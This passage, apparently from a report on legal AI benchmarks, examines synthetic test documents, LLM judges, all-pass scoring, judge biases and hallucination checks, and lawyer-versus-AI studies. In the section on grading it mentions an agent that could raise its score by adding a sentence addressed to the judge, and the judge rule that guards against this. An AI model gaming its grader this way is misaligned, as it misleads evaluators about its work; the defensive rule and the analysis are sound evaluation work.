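No published study seems to compare the same AI systems on synthetic and real versions of the same legal work. Ahuja used both kinds of document, but for different tasks. Models extracted fields from synthetic documents with 100% accuracy and reconciled account balances with 79.9%. On real filings, they scored 96.4% for summaries and 88.1% for comparisons. The tasks differ so much in difficulty that these figures can't be used to measure the effect of synthetic documents.

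Outside law, the results are mixed. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) compared models' scores on human-written questions with their scores on questions that models generated from documents. The correlation was 0.743, where 1 is a perfect correlation. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote the questions, the correlation was only 0.276, apparently because its questions were too easy. The study of search systems found moderate to high agreement between the synthetic and human-based rankings, but it used only one collection.

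A careful synthetic benchmark will therefore probably rank very good models above very bad ones. Its scores are less trustworthy, because tidy files and obvious issues raise them while accidental contradictions and errors in the answer key lower them. Nobody has measured which effect is larger in LAB.

### Checking a synthetic benchmark

A builder should first check that the task can be solved from the files. For each criterion, a lawyer who hasn't seen the specification finds the passage in the files that supports it. Software can help by searching the assigned files for the right name or figure. At five minutes per criterion, a task with 57 criteria takes just under five hours. The lawyer should also answer the main legal questions before seeing the key. Doing so would probably have caught Ahuja's error.

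The next step is to compare the documents with each other. Software can extract every party, date, amount and defined term into one table and list the conflicts. The builder removes the conflicts it planted from the list, and a lawyer decides which of the others to fix. For a collection like Harvey's fictional firm, the builder should also search for facts in matters that aren't supposed to contain them.

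A blind test shows whether the documents look real. Lawyers get, say, 20 synthetic and 20 real documents in random order and label each one real or synthetic, with a reason. Someone guessing will get about 20 of the 40 right on average, and will get 27 or more right only about 2% of the time. The reasons are often more useful than the score, because the builder can act on a comment such as "every email has three paragraphs." Marino and colleagues' plausibility ratings are weaker evidence, since their experts had no real documents to compare with the synthetic ones. Before showing lawyers the instruction, the builder can also ask them to guess which passages are planted.

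The most informative check is to run several models on a small set of real matters and compare the rankings. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) sets a sensible minimum for synthetic tests, which is that models should come out in the same order as on real data, even if their scores differ. Spearman's rank correlation measures this:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models finish in the order A, B, C, D, E on the synthetic tasks and B, A, C, E, D on the real ones. Four models move by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. With only five models, a random order would give a ρ of at least 0.8 about once in 15 times. A firm that bought the top model on the synthetic tasks would also get only the second-best model on the real ones.

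Ten models would give a clearer answer than five, and they should include some from the same family as the generator, to see whether those models do worse on the real files. A law firm is well placed to run this test because it can use its own closed matters, if its duties to clients allow it, without publishing the documents.

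## Grading the work and computing the score

If LAB's 120 private tasks average 60 criteria each, grading one model's work takes 7,200 pass-or-fail decisions. At one minute per decision, a lawyer charging $500 an hour would need 120 hours and cost $60,000, and Vals AI ranks 44 models. LLM judges therefore do the grading. The score's value depends on how well they grade and on how the benchmark combines thousands of passes and fails into one number.

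### From a file to a verdict

When an agent finishes, it lists the files it is submitting, and software converts them into a format a judge can read. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the next steps for its version of LAB. If a filename differs even slightly from the one in the instruction, the file counts as missing (Harvey is more lenient). A criterion fails automatically if the agent produced none of the files it applies to. Otherwise, a judge receives the instruction, the agent's work and the criterion, and returns "pass" only if the work satisfies the criterion as described.

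Mercor describes LAB's judge as checking the criteria one at a time. Artificial Analysis also sends several together and instructs the judge to decide each one separately, presumably so that it has to read a long memo only once. The prompt tells the judge to ignore any text in the work that addresses it or requests a different verdict. Without this instruction, an agent might raise its score by adding a sentence to the memo. Harvey's current format requires the judge to write its reasoning before the verdict, so a surprising verdict is easier to check.

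Even a pass/fail criterion can require judgment. Suppose a criterion required the Crestview memo to say that a waiver request must reach Pinnacle at least 30 days before closing. If closing is on July 1 and the memo says "Pinnacle must receive the request by June 1", most lawyers would accept this, but a judge that applies the criterion literally might fail it because the memo never mentions 30 days. In Artificial Analysis' version, the judge doesn't get the client matter, so it can only work out the interval if the memo gives the closing date.

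Converting the files can also cause errors. Lawyers usually negotiate a contract by sending back a redline, a copy that shows every insertion and deletion. Word stores these tracked changes as special markup. LAB's software didn't preserve this markup when it read the agents' files, so the judges couldn't see the changes, as Vals AI found. An agent that correctly struck out a clause could fail a criterion about the deletion. The judges also couldn't tell a proper redline from a contract that an agent had retyped without marking its changes, which opposing lawyers wouldn't accept.

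Vals AI's fix is now part of Harvey's public code. Harvey has since made Word comments visible to the judges too, which matters because lawyers often explain a change in a comment. Vals AI also corrected the way the agent's tools handle certain folder names, so that files saved under those names reach the judges. The redline fix could change scores even though the rubric stayed the same. A builder can catch most such faults by printing exactly what the judge receives for a few tasks and having a lawyer read it.

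### Combining several judges

Vals AI uses GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges. It calculates an all-pass rate from each judge's verdicts and averages the two to get the final score. If one judge passes every criterion and the other fails one, the task counts as half complete. The leading score of 27.1% matches 65 passes out of 240 verdicts, two for each of the 120 tasks.

Artificial Analysis began grading in July 2026 with a single judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, after testing it against a panel of leading models. The current version uses three judges: GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5. Each criterion scores 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on how many judges pass it. The all-pass score for a task is the share of judges that pass every criterion.

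Harvey has also used more than one judge. According to *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), it graded each run several times with models from different families and averaged the results to prevent bias.

### How well judges agree with lawyers

Published agreement figures range from moderate to good, depending on what the judge has to decide. *LexRubric* reports 79% agreement between Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, and three legal experts, who marked six models' answers to 50 questions.

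The judge did better at ranking the models. On average, it put two models in the same order as an expert 90% of the time. Three other LLM judges ordered about 99% of pairs the same way it did, but that comparison was easier because it covered all 18 models, including some very weak ones. LLM judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes, so a lawyer's verdict is much better evidence than a second model's.

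Agreement was lower in *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark for writing appellate judgments. Four legal experts reviewed 50 cases, and the automated judge's kappa with them was 0.452 on the one dimension with fixed categories. Correlations on the other dimensions ranged from 0.453 for factual consistency to 0.770 for verdict consistency. *AppellateGen* calls this alignment robust, but a correlation of 0.453 leaves most of the variation in the experts' scores unexplained. It's also worrying that the correlation was lowest for factual consistency, which many people would expect to be the easiest dimension for a machine to check.

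Grading seems to be more reliable when the questions are narrow and the LLM judge is a strong model. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two groups of licensed Korean lawyers marked answers to 44 problems, deciding for each legal issue whether the answer mentioned it and whether it reached the right conclusion. The lawyers agreed strongly with each other. Of ten LLM judges given the same task, the strong Gemini and GPT models also agreed well with the lawyers, while weaker open models agreed much less.

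The most negative result comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), in which GPT-4o marked several models' answers to the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, but it gave every answer a higher score than the examining committee did. The two roughly agreed on style and language. On substance, GPT-4o praised the use of legal provisions and the flow of the argument, and overlooked many of the weaknesses the committee listed. GPT-4o is obsolete and the sample was tiny, so this is weak evidence about today's LLM judges. But benchmark builders should still watch for an LLM judge that rewards answers for sounding like good legal writing.

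A raw agreement rate can mislead when the work is good. If a model meets 96% of the criteria, a judge that passed everything would be right 96% of the time without ever finding a fault. A builder should therefore report separately how often the judge fails correct items and how often it passes incorrect ones.

*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for German law, includes sensible further checks on its judge, GPT-5.4-mini. The judge scores most answers on ten aspects of quality, such as finding the issues and applying the law to the facts, and software converts the total to the German scale of 0 to 18. The researchers ran the judge three times on part of the benchmark to see how much its scores varied by chance. They also compared it with five other LLM judges and with several human graders. If all the models shared the same misunderstanding of German law, the judge could score consistently and agree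 with the other models but still disagree with the human graders.

### Known biases

LLM judges tend to favour work by their own model family. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether this also happens with pass/fail criteria. They used two benchmarks in which a program can check every criterion, so whether an answer passed was not a matter of opinion. Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failed criterion when they had written the answer themselves. For example, a judge that wrongly passed 10% of other models' failures would wrongly pass more than 15% of its own.

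On HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose criteria leave more room for opinion, the bias changed models' scores by up to 10 points. Using several judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Legal criteria range from whether a date is correct to whether a recommendation is adequate, so the size of the bias probably depends on how many of a benchmark's criteria call for judgment.

Artificial Analysis looked for this bias in its LAB panel and found very little. The Vals AI ranking shows no obvious sign of it either. Its judges come from OpenAI and Anthropic, but models from Google and Meta hold the top five places, and Claude Fable 5.2 completes only 5.0% of tasks. A smaller bias could still narrow or widen the gaps between models. A benchmark builder could ignore each judge's verdicts on models from its own family, but then different panels would grade different models, and a strict judge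 would lower the scores of only some of them.

LLM judges may also prefer long answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five judge models 50 pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, with more words but no new facts. On a scale where zero means no preference, three judges favoured the padded answer by 0.24 to 0.44, while Claude slightly preferred the short one (−0.12). People share this preference to some extent. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for spoken conversation, length bias was 17.3% for LLM judges and 12.9% for humans.

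In both of these studies, judges chose between two answers. In LAB, a judge marks one piece of work at a time, so padding should have less effect on the marks. But LAB's rubrics give an agent little reason to be brief, and Artificial Analysis does not adjust its LAB scores for length, as it does HealthBench scores.

### The arithmetic of all-pass scoring

The argument for LAB's all-pass rule is that a missing issue could, according to Grupen and colleagues, change the economics of the deal, force the team to redo the analysis before closing, or cause trouble afterwards. A partner also can't tell which issue is missing without repeating much of the work. This is a good reason to fail a memo that misses an issue, but LAB applies the rule to all its criteria, so omitting a severity label fails a memo just as omitting the largest contract does.

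Gemini 4 Argon, the leader of the Vals AI ranking in November 2026, met 96.3% of the criteria but completed only 27.1% of the tasks. Random misses would have produced an even lower rate, if every task has 60 criteria, each criterion is equally likely to be missed, and one miss doesn't make another more likely:

expected all-pass rate = 0.963⁶⁰ ≈ 0.10

The real rate is more than two and a half times as high. Differences in rubric length can't explain the gap. According to Artificial Analysis, the private rubrics have between 44 and 90 criteria, with a median of 55. Even if every rubric had only 44, the formula would give 19%. So the model's misses must cluster in some of the tasks.

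This is probably because some tasks are harder than others and because an agent that overlooks an issue misses several criteria at once. In the Crestview task, for example, each issue has four to nine criteria. With 60 criteria per task, Gemini 4 Argon misses about 2.2 per task on average. All of those misses are in the 73% of tasks it doesn't complete, so it misses about three criteria per failed task on average.

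The clustering of missed criteria is even clearer in a weaker model. Hugging Face's *Don't Train the Model* (2026) describes an open model that, after automatic changes to its harness, met 80.1% of the criteria and completed 5.0% of the tasks. If its misses were independent, with 60 criteria per task, it would have completed about two tasks in a million.

Errors by the judge also matter much more under this rule. Suppose that a memo is flawless, that its rubric has 60 criteria, and that the judge wrongly fails 1% of correct items, independently of each other:

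chance that flawless work passes = 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55

Almost half of all flawless memos would then count as failures, even though their criterion pass rate would fall only from 100% to 99%. If the judges in the Vals AI ranking had this error rate and never passed a flawed memo by mistake, Gemini 4 Argon's score of 27.1% would mean that about half of its work was flawless.

Nobody seems to have published the error rate of LAB's judges, but we can estimate a rough upper limit from the scores. If the rate were 2.2%, even a model that did everything right would pass only about 26% of tasks. The judges' error rate on Gemini 4 Argon's work is therefore probably below 2.2%, unless their errors cluster in certain tasks or they pass many flawed memos.

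Judges can pass a flawed memo, but this is less likely when they also sometimes fail criteria that the memo meets. Suppose a memo misses one of 60 criteria, and the judge wrongly passes 10% of unmet criteria and wrongly fails 1% of met ones. The memo is counted as completing the task only if the judge wrongly passes the missed criterion and correctly passes the other 59. The chance of this is 0.10 × 0.99⁵⁹, or about 5.5%.

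### Reducing the judges' errors

Averaging the all-pass rates of several judges, as both rankings do, doesn't remove this problem. If each of three judges wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that a memo meets, a flawless memo still scores 55% on average. If two judges both had to pass it on every criterion, the memo would succeed only about 30% of the time.

Taking a majority vote on each criterion before applying the all-pass rule would work much better. A criterion that the memo meets would then fail only if at least two of the three judges marked it wrongly. If the judges' errors were independent, this would happen about 0.03% of the time, and a flawless memo would pass about 98% of the time. The actual benefit would be smaller, because all three judges may make the same error on an ambiguous criterion, but voting would presumably still remove many isolated errors. Artificial Analysis already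 uses a three-judge majority for a benchmark on medical records.

Lawyers can also settle the disagreements. Label Studio's *How Legalbenchmarks.ai Built a Domain-Specific AI Benchmark* describes how a community project led by Anna Guo, a practising lawyer, tested contract drafting. The team first adjusted the prompts of two LLM judges to align their verdicts with experts' verdicts on sample drafts. Both judges then evaluated each draft. If they disagreed, a legal expert read the task and both judges' reasoning and made the final decision. The experts also checked some of the drafts on which the judges agreed.

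These spot checks are important because a mistake shared by all the judges would never show up as a disagreement. Letting the expert read the judges' reasoning saves time, but it may make a confident wrong argument more persuasive. It would be more cautious to have the expert decide first and read the reasoning afterwards.

The cost for LAB would be manageable. If two judges disagreed on 2% of 7,200 criteria, a lawyer would have to settle 144 disputes for each model. At five minutes each, this would take 12 hours and cost $6,000. A tester who only wants the all-pass rate can save more by skipping the disputes in any task where both judges marked the same criterion as failed, since that task will almost certainly fail.

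### False statements that no criterion covers

A judge with a rubric checks whether the memo contains what the rubric's author asked for. The rubric gives it no basis for penalising a false statement that the author didn't foresee. Suppose the Crestview memo meets all 57 criteria but adds that Pinnacle has already agreed to waive its rights, which appears in none of the documents. No criterion is likely to cover this invented waiver, so the memo would pass. The buyer might then close the deal without a waiver and lose the exclusive licence.

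Harvey found in its own studies that lawyers often chose between two otherwise thorough answers on the basis of hallucinations in them. Artificial Analysis therefore worked with Harvey to add a separate hallucination check to version 1.1 of its LAB ranking. The check covers three kinds of false statement: those that contradict the source documents, those that attribute something to a document that doesn't contain it, and specific claims about the matter that have no basis in the files.

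The check has two stages. One judge reads the work and the documents and lists possible false statements, with quotations as evidence. A second judge, called the skeptic, compares each item with the same documents. It can uphold the item, dismiss it or merge it with another, and it reconsiders the item's seriousness. A single material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, reduces the score for the task to zero. Minor errors appear in the results but don't affect the score.

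The skeptic dismisses anything outside the scope of the check and tends to read that scope narrowly. This protects agents from false accusations but probably lets some real errors through. Accidental contradictions in synthetic files could also complicate this check, because an agent that repeats either version contradicts a source.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 shows how much the check can matter. It met 96.0% of the criteria, the highest rate among the 15 leading entries, but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored only 8.9%. If its hallucinations were scattered at random, only about 19% of its tasks would be free of them. Astra for Law 6.2, OpenAI's legal system, met slightly fewer criteria (94.4%) but averaged only 0.03 material hallucinations per task. It came first with 20.8%, although a buyer who compared only criterion pass rates would have preferred Muse Spark.

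The check doesn't test whether statements of law are correct, and it doesn't cover citations of cases and statutes. A memo could therefore cite an invented precedent and still get full marks, even though invented precedents have embarrassed lawyers in court.

The second reason is that Artificial Analysis chose an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol, as the checker. Among the 15 leading entries, the eight from OpenAI have between 0.03 and 0.09 material hallucinations per task, while the seven from other companies have between 0.36 and 1.68. Pombal and colleagues' results suggest that a judge may be too lenient toward models from its own family. OpenAI's models may really hallucinate that much less, and Artificial Analysis did compare several possible checkers before choosing this one, but the gap would be more convincing if a panel of checkers from different companies also found it.

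### Which score answers which question

Artificial Analysis also reports a near-pass rate, which allows a memo to miss one or two criteria as long as it contains no material hallucination. It sets the allowance as a number of misses because a percentage would permit more misses on longer rubrics. For example, 5% would permit two misses on a rubric with 44 criteria and four on one with 90.

The table shows how four invented memos would score under each method. The rubric has 60 criteria. For the weighted score, ten important criteria are worth five points each and the other 50 are worth one.

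| Memo | Criterion pass rate | Weighted score | Near-pass (one miss allowed) | All-pass | All-pass with hallucination check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses one minor criterion | 98% | 99% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Misses one important criterion | 98% | 95% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Overlooks an issue with one important and five minor criteria | 90% | 90% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Meets every criterion but invents a waiver | 100% | 100% | Fail | Pass | Fail |

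The criterion pass rate measures how much of the required content the system produces. It's the most useful score for a developer because it rises long before whole tasks start to pass. The open model that Hugging Face tested met 63.4% of the criteria before the changes to its harness, but its all-pass rate was zero, the same as a blank page would get. For a similar reason, Harvey trains its own model on a score that combines criteria met and issues solved, with a bonus for perfect work. But a high criterion pass rate doesn't show that anyone can rely on the result. In the Vals AI ranking, Qwen 4 Max met slightly more criteria than Muse Ember (95.7% against 95.5%) but completed fewer tasks (21.3% against 25.0%).

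A weighted score reflects how serious the omissions are, which is closer to what a client cares about. But it is only as reliable as its weights, and it can still be too high. The memo in the table that misses an important criterion gets 95%.

The near-pass rate shows how often the work is one or two corrections from complete, although a lawyer still has to find them. Errors by the judge also affect it much less than they affect the all-pass rate. At the 1% error rate above, a flawless memo would pass 88% of the time with one miss allowed and 98% with two, compared with 55% when no misses are allowed. If a model's near-pass rate is far above its all-pass rate, someone should check whether the last missing items are real mistakes, judge errors or faults in the rubric.

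The all-pass rate with the hallucination check comes closest to measuring how often a lawyer could use the work without finding anything missing or invented. It's the right score for a firm that wants to hand over a whole task, provided the firm agrees with the rubric and checks the law separately. A firm whose lawyers will review every draft would learn more from the near-pass rate and the number of material hallucinations, because missing points and false statements largely determine how long the review takes.

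## Checking scores against lawyers' judgment and lawyers' work

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is meant to measure. A score for legal memos can fail by omitting part of what makes a memo good, such as sound strategy, or by rewarding something irrelevant, such as length. More consistent grading solves neither problem. Two graders who apply the same incomplete rubric can agree on every criterion and both pass a memo that no partner would send.

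A builder can check for this by asking experienced lawyers which answers are better and seeing whether the scores rank them the same way. The builder can also have lawyers do the tasks themselves and mark their work by the same rules. If good lawyers score badly, the tasks may be very hard, the lawyers may have had too little time, or the rules may give points for something other than good legal work.

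Both checks depend on lawyers' judgment, and lawyers often disagree. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading written legal answers, cites an experiment in which 17 US law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when graders agree perfectly, was only 0.58 for a single professor's grades. Averaging the grades of k professors makes them more reliable:

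reliability of the average = 0.58k ÷ [1 + 0.58(k − 1)]

This gives 0.73 for two professors and 0.85 for four, if their errors are independent. A benchmark that disagrees with one partner may therefore be right, but disagreement with a panel of partners is stronger evidence that the benchmark is wrong.

### An experiment with three levels of quality

In JudgmentBench, released in May 2026, Yang and colleagues tested whether rubric scores match lawyers' preferences. They compared two ways of marking the same kind of answer: scoring each answer with a rubric, and comparative judgment, in which a lawyer reads two answers and picks the better one.

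Such a test needs an independent way to know which answers are better. If the rubric defines quality, rubric scores are right by definition, and the same is true of preferences if they define it. Yang and colleagues therefore tried to produce answers that differed in quality by design. They took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench and had Claude Opus 4.6 answer each one at an excellent, good and intermediate level. The prompts differed only in the level requested, which applied to all six of these qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions of each answer so that the result for a task wouldn't depend on one unusually good or bad version.

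The 51 lawyers who marked the answers had a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large US firms and took part pro bono, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited the rest. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level. Lawyers alternated between scoring all three answers with BigLaw Bench's rubric on one task and comparing them in pairs on the next. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

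Comparative judgment recovered the intended order much better than rubrics did. For each task, Yang and colleagues pooled all the lawyers' judgments into one ranking of the three levels and calculated its rank correlation with the intended order. A perfect ranking scores 1, swapping two neighbouring levels gives 0.5, and random rankings average 0. The mean was 0.908 for comparative judgment and 0.150 for rubrics. Comparative judgment put excellent above intermediate on 29 of the 30 tasks. Rubrics did so on 17, compared with about 15 expected by chance.

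They also calculated the share of pairs in which an individual lawyer preferred the answer from the higher level, or gave it the higher rubric score, counting ties as half. This win rate was 66.9% for comparative judgment and 54.2% for rubrics, compared with 50% for guessing.

The difference looks much smaller on this measure because pooling removes a lot of random error. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer picks the better answer 67% of the time, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 93% of the time with 17 lawyers and about 80% with five. So 0.908 applies to a large panel, and a firm that asks one partner to choose between two memos can expect the partner to pick the better one closer to 67% of the time.

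Adding graders improves rubric scores less, because all the graders use the same criteria. If those criteria give no credit for what makes the excellent answer better, more graders will make the scores more precise but leave the answers in the wrong order.

Comparative judgment was also faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison against 4.7 minutes per rubric score.

### How much of the result is length?

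The excellent answers were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones. In 99.3% of the comparisons, the longer answer came from the higher level, so a lawyer could have picked the higher-level answer almost every time by choosing the longer one. The speed of the comparisons also suggests that some lawyers took shortcuts, since two minutes is very little time to compare two legal documents, even for someone who has already read one of them.

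Yang and colleagues investigated this by having 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their pairs again with the lengths reversed. They kept the excellent answer and generated a longer version of the weaker one. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version had about 2,000. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, so the lawyers slightly preferred the answers from the lower levels.

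To estimate the effect of length, the researchers assumed that being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it:

win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L

L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else. Solving the equations gives 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q. If the answers were equally long, the excellent answer would win 57% of the time, and about two thirds of its original advantage would disappear. This estimate is rough, and the share of the advantage that remains could plausibly be from 6% to 57%.

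The same reduction would lower the overall win rate from 66.9% to about 56%, barely above the rubrics' 54.2%. But this comparison is unfair to comparative judgment, because longer answers probably meet more rubric criteria too, and the follow-up didn't include rubric scoring. Length can also be a sign of quality, since a memo that deals with the exceptions needs more words than one that ignores them. The longer versions of the weaker answers may have added useful analysis.

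### Why the rubrics didn't separate the answers

On any single criterion, answers from different levels scored the same about three quarters of the time. The excellent answer scored higher than the intermediate one in 14.1% of cases and lower in 10.5%, so most of the differences cancelled out.

Alexander describes how two systems can get the same credit for mentioning the right legal standard, even though one merely states it while the other explains its elements, applies them to the facts and deals with competing interpretations. This happens when a criterion checks only whether the standard appears.

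The BigLaw Bench rubrics may be especially prone to this problem. They date from 2024, when models were much weaker, and the 30 in the experiment have only 13 criteria each on average. One of the tasks is to find the provisions in a services agreement that a change of control would trigger, and its rubric has three criteria. LAB's rubric for the similar Crestview task has 57. LAB's rubrics might therefore do better in the same experiment, but there seems to be no published test of this.

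The three quality levels are another weak point. A real memo may be thorough but unclear, whereas in the experiment all six qualities rose and fell together. An attorney with more than 30 years' experience thought the variation was realistic, but when GPT-5.4 compared excellent answers with good ones, it chose the excellent answer only 69 times out of 100. Some of the lawyers' "wrong" choices may therefore have been the better answers.

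Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience followed the intended order least closely, with win rates of 55.7% for comparisons and 50.6% for rubrics. They may dislike long memos or notice faults that the prompts didn't control.

Employees of Harvey and Snorkel AI helped write the paper, and Harvey supplied the tasks. Harvey had no obvious reason to want a result that makes its rubrics look weak.

The experiment shows that experts can write and review a rubric whose scores barely reflect a difference in quality that other experts notice, though it doesn't prove that rubrics in general are bad. A builder could test its own rubrics by taking two models' answers of similar length to each of 20 tasks and having five lawyers pick the better answer in each pair. At five minutes per choice and $500 an hour, this would cost about $4,200. If the rubric gives the higher score to the majority's choice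 on only 11 or 12 of the 20 tasks, it needs more work.

### What a preference can't show

Researchers usually turn pairwise choices into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a strength, θ:

chance that A beats B = e^θ(A) ÷ [e^θ(A) + e^θ(B)]

If A's strength is 0.7 higher than B's, A wins about 67% of the time. The model uses only the difference in strength, so its predictions would stay the same if every system improved by the same amount. The ratings therefore can't show whether any of the memos is good enough to send. For example, lawyers will still pick a winner when both Crestview memos miss the deadline for Pinnacle's waiver.

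A preference also doesn't show where the error is, the way a failed criterion does. A lawyer who chooses quickly may not look up the citations. Alexander warns that a real case that doesn't support the statement it's cited for can be more dangerous than an invented one, because everything about it looks credible.

Preference tests are still common. Yang and colleagues list OpenAI's GDPval, which includes legal tasks, and Scale AI's SEAL rankings. Harvey has its own version, BigLaw Bench: Arena. Preference tests can also be combined with rubrics. For example, lawyers could read the rubric before choosing, so that they know which points matter but can still consider the whole memo.

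A builder could also create a rough pass mark by mixing in memos that a partner has already approved for a client. A system that wins half of its comparisons with these memos has roughly reached that standard. This works only if the lawyers don't know which memos the system wrote. In the experiment reported in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students judged the same two documents under different labels. Comparing them side by side for correctness, 35 preferred the document labeled "human", 7 preferred the one labeled "AI", and 33 had no preference. The bias was smaller among lawyers than among students. Participants also clearly preferred the wordier document, and hiding who wrote each memo wouldn't remove that bias.

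### When lawyers disagree for good reason

In JudgmentBench, a lawyer who departs from the intended order counts as wrong. Guha, the first author of LegalBench, assumes instead in LegalBench2 that experts may reasonably disagree about which of two answers is better. LegalBench2 covers fields including transactional work, litigation, legal education, civil legal aid and arbitration, and uses the choices of several attorneys to rank the answers. Guha proposes separate leaderboards for individual attorneys, which would let a partner who likes short, blunt memos see which model writes them best.

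How a firm should read a win rate depends on why its lawyers disagree. Suppose ten lawyers compare systems A and B on many tasks, and A wins 60% of the time. Each lawyer may prefer A on about 60% of the tasks because its work is usually slightly better. Or six lawyers may always prefer A and four always prefer B, because they want different things from a memo. A single ranking puts A first in both cases, but in the second case four of the lawyers should be using B. To tell the two cases apart, the firm needs many choices from each lawyer.

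Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, looked for a shared standard among 16 American professors of contract law. The professors wrote short answers to questions that students typically ask in office hours. They then judged 2,918 anonymous pairs of answers, choosing from each pair the answer they would rather give a student. The answers came from their peers and two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM.

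When two professors compared the same two answers, one from Gemini and one from a colleague, they agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on questions about a particular case or statute, and 65% on hypotheticals and general doctrine. Salinas and colleagues conclude that the professors share a professional standard, because agreement was well above the lowest rate possible given the win rates.

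A stricter test compares the professors' actual agreement with the agreement expected if each one independently chose Gemini 76% of the time, its average win rate. The expected agreement is 0.76² + 0.24², or about 63%. By this rough calculation, there is good evidence of a shared standard on policy questions, but little on hypotheticals. That is surprising, because policy questions seem the most open to personal opinion.

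### How lawyers score on the same tasks

The professors preferred the AI answer to a colleague's answer 75% of the time. They flagged 12.1% of the professors' answers as harmful to students' learning, compared with 3.5% of the AI answers. But the most successful professor won about half of the comparisons with AI answers. Longer answers won more often, but the AI answers did better than their length and style would predict.

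Four other comparisons are closer to legal practice. Vals AI's February 2025 study gave lawyers and AI tools seven kinds of task, and its *VLAIR* did the same for legal research in October. LegalBenchmarks.ai, Anna Guo's community project, tested contract drafting, and LawNext reported the results in *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025). Thomson Reuters compared its CoCounsel product with expert-written reference answers.

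| Study | Lawyers | Time and tools | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI, February 2025 | Independent lawyers found by Cognia Law, a legal services company | Two weeks, without generative AI | An LLM judge, with a second review of failing scores |
| Vals AI, October 2025 | Lawyers from a US firm with experience of legal research | Two weeks, with any research tools except generative AI | At least two lawyers or law librarians per answer, blind |
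| LegalBenchmarks.ai (LawNext), September 2025 | In-house commercial lawyers with ten years' experience on average | Nearly 13 minutes per task on average; tools not stated | LLM judges and expert reviewers; blinding not stated |
| Thomson Reuters (Alexander), August 2026 | Attorneys who wrote the reference answers | An estimated six hours per task; tools not stated | Experienced attorneys; blinding not stated |

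In the February study, the lawyers received the work as if it came from an ordinary client. That made their effort more realistic than it would have been in an obvious test, but Vals AI doesn't report how many lawyers took part. If there were only a few, their scores may say little about lawyers in general. The results were:

| Task | Lawyers | Best AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting information | 71.1% | 75.1% (Harvey) |
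| Questions about a document | 70.1% | 94.8% (Harvey) |
| Summarising | 50.3% | 77.2% (CoCounsel) |
| Redlining | 79.7% | 65.0% (Harvey) |
| Analysing transcripts | 53.7% | 77.8% (Harvey) |
| Writing chronologies | 80.2% | 80.2% (Harvey) |
| Research in US company filings | 70.1% | 55.2% (Oliver) |

Comparing lawyers with the best of four tools favours the tools, because the top score will usually owe something to luck. On extraction, the four tools averaged 70.4%, slightly below the lawyers. The reported margin of error for that task is about 3.2 points for both the lawyers and Harvey, and appears to be one standard error. The four-point difference between them could therefore easily be chance. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the tools' leads of more than 20 points on three other tasks.

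The October results were closer. The three legal AI products and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, citation quality for 40%, and clarity and presentation for 10%. The lawyers did better than the AI products on four of the ten types of question.

Vals AI also reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions. The products led by an average of 31 points on those questions, and the lawyers led by an average of 9 points where they were ahead. These figures imply an average AI lead of 21 points (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but the products' overall scores were 5 to 9 points above the lawyers'. Vals AI must have calculated some of these figures on a different basis, so the 31-point margin is best ignored.

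The drafting study covered 13 AI tools and 30 tasks. It counted a draft as reliable if it followed the instructions, had the facts right and was legally adequate. By this measure, 56.7% of the lawyers' drafts were reliable, compared with an average of 57% for the AI tools. The best lawyer scored 70% and the best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 73.3%, a difference of one draft over 30 tasks. The study assessed 450 drafts, or 15 per task, so the lawyers can have written only one or two drafts for each task.

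Attorneys preferred CoCounsel's work to the reference answer on nearly 40% of the Thomson Reuters tasks, considering correctness, completeness, readability and fitness for professional use. The reference answers were probably more careful than everyday work, because attorneys had drafted and reviewed them for use as a standard. Matching them is a harder test than beating a lawyer who has 13 minutes, but the 40% figure doesn't show how bad CoCounsel's work was on the other tasks.

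Some of the organisations behind these studies had an interest in the results. Thomson Reuters was testing its own product. Vals AI had a commercial relationship with at least one participating vendor in each of its studies, and it let vendors withdraw before publication. HumanSignal, which makes the Label Studio software that LegalBenchmarks.ai used for grading, has promoted the drafting study as an example of what its product can do.

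### What the lawyers lost marks for

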